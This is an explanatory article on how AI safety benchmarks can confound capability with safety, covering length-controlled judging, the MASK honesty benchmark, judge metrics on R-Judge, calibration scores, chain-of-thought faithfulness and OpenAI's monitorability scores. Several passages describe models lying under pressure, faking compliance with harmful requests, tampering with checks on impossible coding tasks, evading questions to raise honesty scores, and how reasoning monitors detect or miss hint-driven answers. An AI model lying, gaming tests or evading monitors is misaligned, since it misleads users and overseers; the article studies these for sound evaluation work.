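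The assumption held well enough to be useful on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.11 points across 33 reward models, with changes from −1.02 to +9.22. Safety is one of the benchmark's four parts, so average accuracy can rise even if accuracy on safety falls. The assumption looks doubtful for harmful requests, because the better answer is often a short refusal.

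### Removing part of what the score should measure

In a hypothetical safety benchmark, for example, a judge compares a model's answers to harmful requests with those of a baseline that always complies. The model refuses half of the requests, in about 50 words each, and the judge prefers these refusals 90% of the time. It complies with the other half in answers as long as the baseline's and wins 50% of those comparisons, so its raw win rate is 70%.

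Length control estimates how the model would do if its answers were as long as the baseline's. The model's answers are that long only when it complied, so without a penalty on φₘ the adjusted win rate is 50%, and the model gets no credit for refusing. If it had refused every request in 50 words, the data would contain no comparisons at equal length, and the result would depend on how strongly the analyst penalised φₘ. Adjusting for apologies would have a similar effect, because apologies usually come with refusals.

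For answer quality, the corresponding worry is that long answers contain more information. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that judges prefer long answers mainly for this reason. Three copies of GPT-4's answer pasted together lost to a single copy more often than they won, so length alone did not help. Answers padded with unrelated detail also lost. Answers that GPT-4 wrote when asked for thorough detail won more often than its ordinary ones.

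They then collected human preferences for GPT-4's answers under three instructions. Every figure below is a win rate against GPT-4 itself. In the last column, the baseline's answer was similar in length.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | People | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | People, similar lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
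| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that length control is unreliable because its scores differ from the first column by up to 24 points. That comparison is unfair because the people in the first column saw answers of different lengths, while length control tries to predict what would happen if the lengths were equal. The last column is closer to the equal-length case, and the length-controlled scores differ from it by 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points.

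The 9.5-point gap still looks like over-adjustment. People preferred the detailed, relevant and logical answers to the baseline's even at similar lengths, and liked them slightly better than the merely detailed ones, but the adjusted score ranks them below both. This is one instruction given to one model, so it shows that over-adjustment can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does.

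Hu and colleagues propose an alternative, AdapAlpaca, which controls length before the judge compares answers. GPT-4 writes reference answers in five length bands, each 200 words wide, and the judge compares a model's answer with the reference from the same band. They used it to check whether DPO, a method of training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, improves models or only makes them wordier. In tests on three sizes of the model TÜLU 2, the DPO versions wrote more, but between two thirds and five sixths of their gain in win rate remained when the compared answers were similar in length.

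Matching may make a reference answer worse by forcing it to a given length, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, and two answers in the same length band can still differ by almost 200 words. Matching also fails for refusals, because a 50-word refusal must be compared with a 50-word answer, and a compliant answer that short may contain little harmful detail.

### When the fitted relation stops holding

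A weight estimated on one set of answers may be wrong for another. In August 2025, Arena found that style affected votes on its search leaderboard differently from votes on ordinary chat. It returned the search leaderboard to the plain Bradley–Terry ranking while it studied the difference.

The same caution applies when researchers reuse a judge for a new purpose. AlpacaEval's judge, GPT-4 Turbo, tended to favour longer answers when rating quality. But when Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant asked GPT-4 Turbo which of two answers was safer, it tended to prefer the original to a wordier copy. A length correction carried over from AlpacaEval would have pushed those safety scores in the wrong direction.

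New models can change the relation even when the judge and the task stay the same. If older models used extra length mostly for padding and newer ones use it to show their reasoning, a weight fitted mostly on the older models will penalise the newer ones too heavily. Refitting the weights helps, but if the same weights apply to all models, it also changes the scores of models that haven't changed.

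### When to adjust

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, draw the problem as a causal diagram in which content and length both shape an answer and influence each other. The two can't be separated in natural answers, so the researchers generate answers that differ in only one. Preferring a longer answer counts as length bias only if its content is no better. To find such cases, they rewrite an answer at a different length, use a classifier to check that its meaning is unchanged, and see whether the reward model reverses its preference.

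Kim and colleagues use these pairs to retrain reward models. Edited pairs also measure the direct effect of length, so they can provide the weight for a statistical correction.

The table matches a correction to each of the four roles that a correlated feature can have.

| Relation to the target property | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Affects the score and is unrelated to the target | Side of the screen, if the site assigns sides at random | Adjust by regression |
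| Affects the score and also varies with the target for some other reason | Padding, if better-informed models also write more | Subtract only the direct effect, measured with edited pairs |
| Results from the target and carries its effect to the score | Short answers, when refusing makes them short | Don't adjust |
| Belongs to the target | Useful information in a medical answer | Don't adjust |

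Length can belong in any of the last three rows, and sometimes in more than one of them within a single benchmark. In a test that mixes harmful and harmless requests, a short response may indicate a refusal when the request is harmful and an unhelpful answer when it is harmless, so a single length weight would be wrong for both. The analyst can fit a separate weight for each type of request, or leave scores on the harmful requests unadjusted.

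If the role of a feature such as answer length is still in dispute, it's better to publish both the raw and adjusted scores. If two models keep the same order on both, they can be ranked without settling the dispute. If the order changes, someone has to read the answers to find out what the extra length contains.

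## Choosing tasks and formulas that give correlated features no credit

A regression can remove a feature's effect only if someone has measured the feature and worked out how it relates to the target property. Benchmark developers can avoid some of this work by choosing a task or scoring formula that gives the feature no credit.

### How MASK separates honesty from accuracy

The invented honesty benchmark needed an independent way to find out what each model believed in order to leave knowledge out of the score. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) identifies a model's beliefs by questioning it about the same fact with and without a reason to lie. It defines a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and wants someone else to accept as true.

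Each example in MASK concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test has five steps:

1. Send the model a pressure prompt, written by a person, that gives it a reason to state something false. The falsehood might help a grant proposal or a press statement, for instance.
2. Ask about the proposition three times in neutral terms. If it has a yes-or-no answer, also ask two related questions.
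3. Have an LLM judge work out which position each response takes on the proposition, if any.
4. Compare the position under pressure with the neutral one. The model is honest if they match and lies if they differ. A third category covers models that evade the question under pressure and models whose neutral answers are inconsistent, which count as having no belief.
5. Compare the neutral position with the truth to get a separate accuracy score.

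A model that wrongly believes the poverty rate was below 5%, and says so under pressure, is honest but inaccurate. If a later version learns the right figure and reports it under pressure, its accuracy rises and its honesty stays the same.

The comparison works only if the pressure changes the model's statements but not its beliefs. Ren and colleagues therefore excluded prompts containing claims of new evidence for the falsehood. They also excluded matters of opinion and obviously fictional scenes, where a false statement would deceive nobody. They rely on the scenario to create an intention to mislead and don't check for one in each answer.

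The dataset has 1,500 examples, and 500 of them are private so that the researchers can detect overfitting to the public ones. About a quarter of the public examples omit the neutral questions because the prompt already contains the facts. The scoring treats those facts as the model's beliefs, so a weak model that misread the prompt could appear to lie.

Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand to check the automatic labels, and the two sets agreed 86.4% of the time. After GPT-4o had answered, they also removed the pressure and asked it whether it had lied. Its replies matched the labels in 83.6% of the cases the benchmark had classed as honest or lying. These figures are respectable, but about one label in seven is in dispute, so small differences between models mean little.

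### Larger models were more accurate but not more honest

MASK scores honesty as 1 − P(lie), the share of examples on which the model doesn't lie. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with the honesty score. Greater knowledge did not raise the honesty score, whereas TruthfulQA's multiple-choice score correlated with capability at 0.81.

However, part of the −0.60 correlation comes from the scoring. When a model has no consistent belief, MASK can't record a lie, so the example counts in the model's favour. Scale Labs' *MASK*, the benchmark's public leaderboard, acknowledges that unclear beliefs raise a model's honesty score. Ren and colleagues found that smaller models gave consistent neutral answers less often, so this rule favours them.

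The same examples also lower the accuracy score. According to *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a blog post about a rerun of the benchmark, the standard report counts a missing belief as "not a lie" for honesty and as incorrect for accuracy. Let b be the share of examples on which a model has a consistent belief, ℓ the share of those on which it lies, and c the share on which its belief is correct. Leaving aside the examples that skip the neutral questions,

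honesty score = 1 − bℓ and accuracy = bc.

Suppose a small and a large model each lie about half of their beliefs, and 90% of each model's beliefs are correct. The small model has beliefs on 40% of the examples and the large one on 90%. The small model scores 80% for honesty and 36% for accuracy, and the large model scores 55% and 81%. The large model looks much less honest, although the two are equally likely to lie about something they believe.

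The published results for Qwen2.5, a family of models that differ mainly in size, suggest how much this matters. The last three columns of the table are calculated from the first two.

| Model size | Honest | Lie | Neither | Honesty score | Honest share of clear results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 15.9% | 15.4% | 68.7% | 84.6% | 51% |
| 1.5B | 25.7% | 26.9% | 47.4% | 73.1% | 49% |
| 7B | 28.9% | 39.0% | 32.1% | 61.0% | 43% |
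| 72B | 23.2% | 49.2% | 27.6% | 50.8% | 32% |

The smallest model has by far the best honesty score because more than two thirds of its results are neither honest nor lies. If we count only the honest results and the lies, the decline from the smallest model to the largest shrinks from 34 points to 19. The smallest model is then honest 51% of the time, but even this may overstate its honesty, because a model whose statements under pressure were unrelated to its beliefs would still match them about half the time on yes-or-no propositions.

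The same thing happens across model families. Llama 3.2 1B lied less often than any other model in the full results (13.1%), but its accuracy was only 23.0%. Its honesty score of 86.9% was higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 73.4%, even though Claude gave honest answers more than three times as often.

Ren and colleagues anticipated the problem and recalculated the scores without the examples on which a model had no belief. The correlation with compute was still negative, but weaker. They also tried a stricter measure, running each pressure prompt ten times and counting the model as lying if it lied even once. With the same examples excluded, this measure had no correlation with compute. These results still support the claim that larger models were not more honest, but the evidence that they were less honest is weaker than the −0.60 correlation suggests.

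A drawback of excluding these examples is that each model is then scored on a different set of questions. A small model may have consistent beliefs only about very well-known facts, and lying about those may be easier or harder than lying about obscure ones. To compare two models, an analyst could use only the examples on which both have a belief. Some evidence supports excluding examples where a model has no belief. Ren and colleagues separately measured how strongly models prefer honest outcomes, such as returning a lost wallet, to dishonest ones, such as falsifying a report. Models with a stronger preference for honesty lied less in MASK, and the correlation was stronger when examples with missing beliefs were excluded.

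AgentHarm has a similar problem. It scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so, as Wang and colleagues point out, an agent that tries to do harm and fails counts as safe. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weaker models they tested, had the highest safety score of the 18 models that completed three of their benchmarks. Testing agents on harmless versions of the same tasks would help show whether such a model refused or was unable to finish.

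### What newer MASK results add

Newer models' honesty scores on the private examples range from about 42% to 96%, according to Scale Labs, including 95% for Claude Sonnet 4 with its reasoning mode on and 43% for Mistral Medium 3. Scale Labs reports that missing beliefs and evasions make up roughly 25–35% of responses for all models, so they could explain only about ten points of the gap between the highest and lowest scores.

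Knowledge doesn't seem to be the main cause either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72% without its reasoning mode and 82% with it, using the same underlying model. The researcher who is rerunning MASK tested seven recent frontier models and found that accuracy still rises with compute. Most of the seven were on or below the old downward trend for honesty, but two were far above it and also among the most accurate. The preview doesn't include these two models' names or scores. If the result holds up, the negative correlation described the models of 2024 and early 2025 and was not a general consequence of scale. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that training a model to be honest lowers its rate of lying, which would be consistent with developers' choices mattering more than size.

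People who report "honesty on MASK" don't always use the same formula. Two groups tried to make models more honest by *steering*, or adding a chosen vector to a model's activations while it generates text. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (Góral, Winkels and Basart, 2025) reports an increase in honesty from 20.8% to 38.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, and *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports an increase from 53.6% to 81.2% for Llama-3.3-70B.

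The larger model looks far more honest even before steering, but it had the lower honesty score in the original MASK results. Llama-3.1-8B was honest on 18.8% of examples and had an honesty score of 76.5%, while Llama-3.3-70B was honest on 24.7% and had a score of 55.1%. Góral and colleagues' starting value is therefore close to the share of honest answers, and the other study's is close to the share of answers that are not lies. If steering made a model evade more questions, only the second formula would give a higher score.

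Honesty scores also depend on which part of the response the judge reads. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found lower scores when it evaluated only the final response, without the written reasoning. A model may state the truth in its reasoning and then tell the user something false. Anyone comparing two MASK scores needs to know which text the judge read.

MASK has done well at keeping knowledge out of its score, but there is less evidence that it measures honesty in general. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) compared lying rates in MASK with how often models faked compliance with harmful requests, and found a correlation of −0.27 across nine models (p = 0.49). It concludes that the two tests capture distinct traits. However, if the nine models are treated as independent, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.79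 to 0.48, so the correlation could still be substantially positive or negative.

*Lies We Can See* (2026) ran MASK on 12 models that also played a game in which impostors must deceive other players. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini had high honesty scores and were about average as impostors, and no test found a significant relation between honesty and winning. The lack of a relation is less troubling for MASK because being able to deceive in a game is different from being inclined to lie when asked for a press statement.

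A narrower criticism is that MASK checks only one proposition per example. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) found that models often tell the truth about that proposition and lie about something else in the same answer, so MASK undercounts deception. The paper adds that this matters less when researchers only want to compare models. That is true if the undercount is similar for every model, but a model that tends to deceive through other claims would appear more honest than it is.

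The choice of prompts may also favour some models. Scale Labs says that the prompt writers worked adversarially against seven models, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two sizes of Llama 3.1. The selected prompts had already worked on at least some of these models, so another model could score higher partly because nobody had tuned the prompts to it.

The honesty score also has a loophole unrelated to missing beliefs. A model that replied "I can't comment on that" to every pressure prompt would never lie, and would score 100%. That makes sense as a measure of how often a model lies, but not of whether users get candid answers. The loophole also matters when a developer uses the score as a limit. According to the LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI set a threshold of 50% for the dishonesty rate, then released Grok Code Fast 1 with a rate of 71.9%. Training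 that model to evade would have been one way to meet the limit. Publishing the shares of honest answers, lies, evasions and missing beliefs separately would let readers see which had changed.

### The F1 score of a judge that always answers "unsafe"

Refusing to comment is a *constant baseline*, a policy that gives the same answer to every item. A metric meant to measure how well a policy distinguishes safe from unsafe items should give a constant baseline a low score. F1, one of the most common classification metrics, doesn't always do so.

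F1 combines two quantities. Recall is the share of unsafe items that the model labels unsafe, and precision is the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Now let a share p of the items be unsafe, and let a model answer "unsafe" every time. It catches every unsafe item, so its recall is 1. A share p of its labels is correct, so its precision is p. Its score is

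F1 = 2p/(1 + p).

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the 571 records of agent behavior are unsafe, so a constant policy that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 2 × 0.527/1.527 = 0.690. Wang and colleagues found that five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, even though all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records somewhat.

The score of the constant policy also depends on the share of unsafe items. It is 0.18 if 10% of them are unsafe, 0.67 if half are, and 0.95 if 90% are. An F1 of 0.90 could therefore be excellent on a benchmark where 10% of items are unsafe, but it is below the constant policy's score where 90% are. The problem is worst on datasets that contain mostly harmful items, as many safety datasets do.

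F1 behaves this way because it doesn't count the safe items that a model correctly labels safe. Safe items affect F1 only when the model labels them unsafe, which lowers precision. Two alternatives use specificity (the true-negative rate), the share of safe items that the model labels safe. *Balanced accuracy* averages recall and specificity. The other alternative multiplies them, and researchers also use this product to measure monitorability, which is how well a reader of a model's written reasoning can predict its behaviour.

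The table compares these metrics on R-Judge. Wang and colleagues published each model's specificity and balanced accuracy, and the models' other values are approximations calculated from those two.

| Policy or model | Recall | Specificity | F1 | Balanced accuracy | Product of rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unsafe" | 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
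| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| o3-mini | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.72 |

Llama 3.1 8B labels nearly everything unsafe, and o3-mini almost never raises a false alarm, but their F1 scores are about the same. Balanced accuracy and the product both rate o3-mini much higher. Unlike F1, they also rank GPT-4.1-nano above the constant policy.

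Balanced accuracy and the product of recall and specificity score guessing differently. If a model outputs "unsafe" at random with probability q, its recall is q and its specificity is 1 − q. Its balanced accuracy is 0.5 for any q, so a score of 0.5 always means no discrimination on average. The product is q(1 − q), which is 0 for a constant answer but 0.25 for a coin toss. A model that gives one answer much more often than the other can therefore have a lower product than a coin toss, even if it discriminates between safe and unsafe cases. For example, Llama 3.1 70B has a balanced accuracy of 0.55 but a product of about 0.11.

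The product of recall and specificity suits uses where failing on either class makes the judge worthless, such as a filter that has to block attacks without blocking ordinary work. Balanced accuracy is better for testing whether a judge can distinguish the classes at all. Computing recall + specificity − 1 rescales balanced accuracy so that every policy that ignores the item scores zero.

Neither balanced accuracy nor F1 removes the influence of capability. In Wang and colleagues' data, both correlated strongly with MMLU scores, F1 slightly more so (0.76). Specificity hardly correlated with them, so a developer who wanted the R-Judge metric least linked to capability would choose it. But a model that labels every record safe gets the maximum specificity of 1. The weak correlation also depends on which models are included, since specificity correlated with MMLU at 0.85 among the first nine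 tested.

Balanced accuracy's higher correlation isn't necessarily a defect. A model has to understand a record to recognise the danger in it, so some of the ability that MMLU measures is part of the skill that R-Judge is meant to test. Specificity avoids the correlation by leaving out the unsafe records, where much of that skill is needed.

### Two ways to measure calibration

The same conflict appears in tests of calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a calibrated model gives 100 answers with 70% confidence, about 70 of them should be correct. A safety researcher might care about calibration because users need to know when to distrust an answer. Ideally, a calibration metric wouldn't reward a model just for knowing more.

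In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues compared two metrics for which lower is better. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between a model's stated probabilities and the actual outcomes. The *root mean square (RMS) calibration error* is calculated by grouping answers by confidence, squaring the difference between each group's confidence and its accuracy, averaging the squares over all the answers, and taking the square root.

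Across chat models, accuracy on MMLU had a 95.5% correlation with the Brier score on the same questions and a 20.1% correlation with RMS calibration error. The correlations were similar for image classifiers, at 98.5% and 15.2%. A developer who reported an improved Brier score as progress on calibration would mostly be reporting that the new model gets more answers right.

The reason is easiest to see in a simple version of the Brier score that covers only the answer the model chose. Take all the answers given with confidence c, and let a be the share of them that are correct. A correct answer costs (1 − c)² and a wrong one costs c², so the average cost is

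a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c² = (c − a)² + a(1 − a).

The Brier score is the average of (c − a)² + a(1 − a) over all levels of confidence, where a is the model's accuracy when its confidence is c. The (c − a)² part is the squared calibration error. The a(1 − a) part, called *refinement*, remains even when the model is perfectly calibrated, and it shrinks as a approaches 1. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence has a Brier score of 0.24, while one that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence scores 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the difference comes entirely from accuracy.

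Ren and colleagues note that the Brier score may isolate calibration when researchers compare calibration methods on a single model, but they recommend RMS calibration error even then. They don't trust a rule that researchers compare safety methods only on a fixed model, because later researchers have ignored similar rules. For example, researchers who first studied robustness to corrupted images proposed metrics that controlled for general ability, but later researchers gradually returned to metrics that did not. Ren and colleagues recommend building the control into the formula, as RMS calibration error does by leaving out refinement.

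### What the calibration error leaves out

But refinement contains more than accuracy. Although a model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every answer has a calibration error of zero, the best possible value, its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check, because it is the same for right and wrong answers.

Another model is also right 70% of the time overall. On half of the questions it is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence, and on the other half it is right 50% of the time and reports 50%. Its calibration error is zero too, but a user can concentrate on checking the second half. Only the Brier score shows the difference:

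- The first model scores 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.
- The second scores ½(0.9 × 0.1) + ½(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.17.

A developer can easily game calibration error by measuring a model's accuracy on similar questions and having the model report that figure as its confidence every time. Its calibration error then falls almost to zero, even though the model has learned nothing about its own mistakes. Making a metric less correlated with capability can therefore make it easier to game, because removing the term that tracks accuracy also removes the penalty for constant confidence.

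The conflict isn't complete, because refinement can be divided further. If A is the model's overall accuracy and Var(a) is the variance of accuracy between the levels of confidence, counting each level by its number of answers, then

Brier score = squared calibration error + A(1 − A) − Var(a).

For both models in the example, the calibration error is 0 and A(1 − A) is 0.21. Var(a) is 0 for the model that always reports 70%. It is 0.04 for the other model, because its two groups are each 0.2 away from the average of 0.7. This accounts for the whole difference between the two scores, 0.21 and 0.17. Overall accuracy enters directly through the A(1 − A) term, so a researcher can leave that term out and report the calibration error together with Var(a). The model that always reports 70% then has a perfect calibration error but gets no credit on Var(a).

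Accuracy still limits Var(a), which can't exceed A(1 − A). A model that is right 95% of the time can reach at most 0.0475, even if its confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. Dividing Var(a) by A(1 − A) puts models on a common scale from 0 to 1. The model with two levels of confidence gets 0.04/0.21, or about 0.19, and the constant policy gets 0. This ratio still depends on the questions, because it's easier to tell right answers from wrong ones when a test mixes very easy and very hard questions, so researchers should compare models on the same ones.

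Changing the difficulty also exposes a fixed confidence level. If the model that always reports 70% gets only 40% of a harder set of questions right, its calibration error rises from 0 to 0.30. A model that recognises hard questions can lower its confidence and avoid much of that increase. A developer who tests calibration on one benchmark of uniform difficulty wouldn't be able to tell the two models apart.

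## Measuring whether a model's written reasoning can be relied on

Most leading language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. A developer can read it, or have another model read it, for signs of cheating or awareness of being tested, but this helps only if the text is related to how the model reached its answer. Written reasoning is *faithful* if it describes the process that produced the answer. Nobody can observe that process directly, so researchers infer faithfulness from behaviour, usually by changing something and checking whether the answer changes. One of the best-known measures of this kind depends heavily on how often the model answers correctly.

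### Taking the reasoning away

In 2023 Lanham and colleagues proposed asking a model the same multiple-choice questions with and without letting it reason first. They argued that if the answer stays the same, the model didn't need the reasoning, which may then be an afterthought. Their unfaithfulness score is the share of questions that get the same answer both times. In one family of models, the score fell as size rose from 810 million to 13 billion parameters, then rose as size increased further to 175 billion. They concluded that a model seems to reason faithfully only if it is capable enough for the task, but not too capable.

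Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the test on three families of open models and found similar trends in some of them. They also found that weak models tend to choose the same answer letter repeatedly. A model that answers "A" to every question gives the same answer with and without reasoning, so it looks very unfaithful even though it has only failed to do the task.

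To correct for this, they shuffled the answer options and counted how often the model, without reasoning, picked the same letter as before. They then divided the unfaithfulness score by that rate, so the strength of the letter preference no longer matters. A model that always answers "A" gets 1/1 = 1, and a model that guesses at random among four letters also gets 0.25/0.25 = 1.

A model that knows the answers can get a high corrected score regardless of what its reasoning contains. Suppose it answers 90% of four-option questions correctly both with and without reasoning. At most 20% of the questions can have a wrong answer in either condition, so at least 80% of its answers must agree. Shuffling the options moves the correct one, so the model picks the same letter only about a quarter of the time. Its corrected score is therefore at least 0.8/0.25 = 3.2.

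Across models and benchmarks, accuracy explained 2.5% of the variance in the original score but 74% in the corrected one. Models' preferences for certain answer letters had hidden the link with accuracy. Bentham and colleagues therefore doubt that either version of the score is a valid measure of faithfulness.

The original argument also has a gap. A large model may, as suggested, hold in its weights the knowledge that its written reasoning would state. That reasoning could then be unnecessary for reaching the answer and still correctly describe why the model gave it.

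### Why detectors need separate scores for right and wrong answers

Later measures are meant to identify individual pieces of unfaithful reasoning. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) tested several of them on FaithCoT-Bench, a dataset in which people labelled reasoning texts from four models as faithful or unfaithful. The labels were very unevenly distributed.

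| Model's answer | Faithful | Unfaithful | Share unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 682 | 107 | 14% |
| Wrong | 281 | 233 | 45% |

Wrong answers account for 233 of the 340 unfaithful texts, or 69%. A detector can therefore do fairly well by predicting mistakes.

The usual metric for such detectors is AUROC, called AUC in earlier sections. Here it is the probability that a random unfaithful text gets a higher suspicion score than a random faithful one. Ties count as half, so guessing gives 0.5.

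A "detector" that only looks up whether the answer was wrong gets an AUROC of 0.70. In 49% of pairs, the unfaithful text has a wrong answer and the faithful text has a right one, so the detector ranks the pair correctly. In another 42%, both answers are right or both are wrong, so the detector ties. Counting each tie as half gives 0.49 + 0.42/2 = 0.70. If the data is limited to wrong answers or to right answers, every pair is a tie and the detector scores exactly 0.5, so the 0.70 comes entirely from the mixture of right and wrong answers in the data.

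Angdembay and colleagues had all the signals they wanted to compare for 633 texts from the two open models, and the table gives AUROC on those texts. The step-removal metric, derived from the 2023 test, deletes one reasoning step at a time and measures how much the probability of the final answer changes. A larger average change is supposed to mean more faithful reasoning. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, was given the question and the reasoning but not the correct answer.

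| Detector | All answers | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up whether the answer was wrong | 0.696 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Step removal, used as intended | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
| LLM judge | 0.771 | 0.832 | 0.635 |

Step removal did worse than guessing because it tended to rate unfaithful reasoning as more faithful. For right answers, the average change in the answer's probability was 0.230 with faithful reasoning and 0.405 with unfaithful reasoning. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has solved a problem can work out a missing step again, while a justification built around an answer is disrupted more easily when a step is missing. If so, step removal measures how strongly the text and the answer depend on each other.

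Reversing the metric's direction helps on right answers. On wrong answers, none of the metrics, including those that measure whether each step follows from earlier ones, was detectably better than chance in either direction. The sample does not rule out a modest effect, since the interval for reversed step removal reaches 0.598.

Even on right answers, length explained one metric's apparent success. A count of reasoning steps without logical support had an AUROC of 0.622 on right answers from all four models. Dividing the count by the total number of steps reduced the AUROC to chance, because longer reasoning has more steps to count.

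The LLM judge did detect something beyond mistakes, scoring 0.782 on the full set of labelled texts, against 0.703 for the lookup. But it too was much weaker on wrong answers (0.679) than on right ones (0.830), and pooling reasoning written by four models also raised the 0.679. When Angdembay and colleagues scored the judge on each model's reasoning separately, it got only 0.60 to 0.66 on wrong answers.

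Splitting the data also requires knowing which texts belong in which half. When Angdembay and colleagues did their analysis, the codes for right and wrong answers were reversed in the benchmark's documentation, so anyone who relied on it would have swapped the two halves in their results. They found the error by comparing the stored answers with the answer key, and the documentation has since been corrected.

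A wrong answer can be evidence of an unfaithful explanation, because poor reasoning may cause both. An auditor who knows the right answers can use mistakes as a warning sign, but a detector that works by noticing mistakes adds little for that auditor. Reading the reasoning is most valuable when the auditor doesn't know the right answer. The labels are also human judgements about a process the annotators couldn't see, and a visible mistake may have made them more likely to call the reasoning unfaithful.

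Researchers can avoid relying on such judgements by creating cases where the cause of an answer is partly known. Angdembay and colleagues compared two ways of doing this. They trained some probes on reasoning from models told to answer first and justify afterwards, but these probes failed to recognise the unfaithful texts in the human-labelled data. Probes trained on answers that a hint had changed did transfer to the human-labelled data, but only for some models and data sources.

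### Asking what a reader can tell

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, OpenAI, December 2025) measures *monitorability* instead of faithfulness. Monitorability is how well a reader of the reasoning can predict a specified property of the model's behaviour. The reader, or monitor, is usually another language model.

A model's written reasoning can be monitorable without being completely faithful. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does long multiplication without writing that 2 × 2 = 4. The reasoning does not describe the whole computation, but any monitor that knows 2 × 2 = 4 can follow it. OpenAI cares about faithfulness only as far as it affects monitoring.

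The 2025 paper uses three kinds of test. In one, the outcome shows what the model did. For example, if the model's program passes all the checks on an impossible coding task, the model must have tampered with something, and the monitor should detect it. Another uses mathematics and physics problems whose possible solutions all rely on known theorems. When the model solves one, the monitor looks for a valid route in its reasoning. These problems can measure only how often the monitor finds a route, because a model with a wrong answer may have used the right theorem but made an arithmetic error.

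The remaining kind changes the prompt, for instance by adding that a professor thinks the answer is D. The monitor has to tell from the reasoning whether this hint influenced the answer. Nobody knows whether it did in any single run, because a model that answers D after the hint might have answered D anyway.

### The adjustment for hints

Guan and colleagues deal with this by running the model many times with and without the hint and comparing the rates. Suppose the hinted answer appears in 60% of runs with the hint and 20% of runs without it. The hint raised the rate by 40 points, so it must account for at least

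(0.60 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 2/3

of the hinted answers. A monitor that flags two thirds of them or more gets full marks for sensitivity. If it flags only half, its *adjusted sensitivity* is

0.50 / (2/3) = 0.75.

The score also needs a penalty for false alarms. A good monitor should stay silent when there was no hint, and when there was a hint but the model chose another answer. Suppose it does so in 95% and 90% of those runs. The overall score is

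0.75 × √(0.95 × 0.90) = 0.69.

This is a version of the product of true-positive and true-negative rates, adapted to cases where the true positives can't be counted.

The square root keeps the two true-negative rates separate so that a monitor can't score well just by recognising the hint. Suppose there are 100 runs with the hint and 100 without, the model resists the hint in 40 runs, and a monitor flags every run with the hint and none of the others. The monitor correctly ignores all 100 runs without the hint but wrongly flags the 40 in which the model resisted it. Pooling these 140 runs would give a respectable true-negative rate of 100/140, or 71%. Multiplying the separate rates, 1 and 0, gives a score of 0.

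Guan and colleagues added two more safeguards. They told the monitor that every run contained the hint, even when it didn't, so that its instructions wouldn't reveal which runs did. They also wrote examples in which the reasoning mentions the hint but reaches the matching answer for some other reason. A monitor that only checked for a mention and a matching answer would flag these examples, but theirs rarely did.

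### How many hint-caused answers the monitor catches

Two thirds is a minimum, and an example from Guan and colleagues shows that the true share can be much higher. Without the hint, a model guesses among four options, so it gives the hinted answer 25% of the time. With the hint, it follows the hint in 80% of runs and guesses in the rest, so it gives the hinted answer in 85% of runs. By the formula, at least (0.85 − 0.25)/0.85, or 71%, of those answers are due to the hint. The true share is 0.80/0.85, or 94%.

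The number of flagged answers that the hint caused is also uncertain. In the worked example, 100 runs with the hint produce 60 hinted answers, and the monitor flags 30 of them. Suppose the hint caused exactly 40 of the 60. If all 30 flags fall on those 40, the monitor caught 75% of them. If 20 of the flags instead fall on the 20 answers that the model would have given anyway, the monitor caught only 10 of the 40, or 25%.

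Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, prove the general result. They call an answer hint-caused if the model gives it with the hint and would not have given it without. Let R be the minimum share of hinted answers due to the hint and s the share that the monitor flags. The share of hint-caused answers that the monitor catches lies between

(s + R − 1)/R and s/R,

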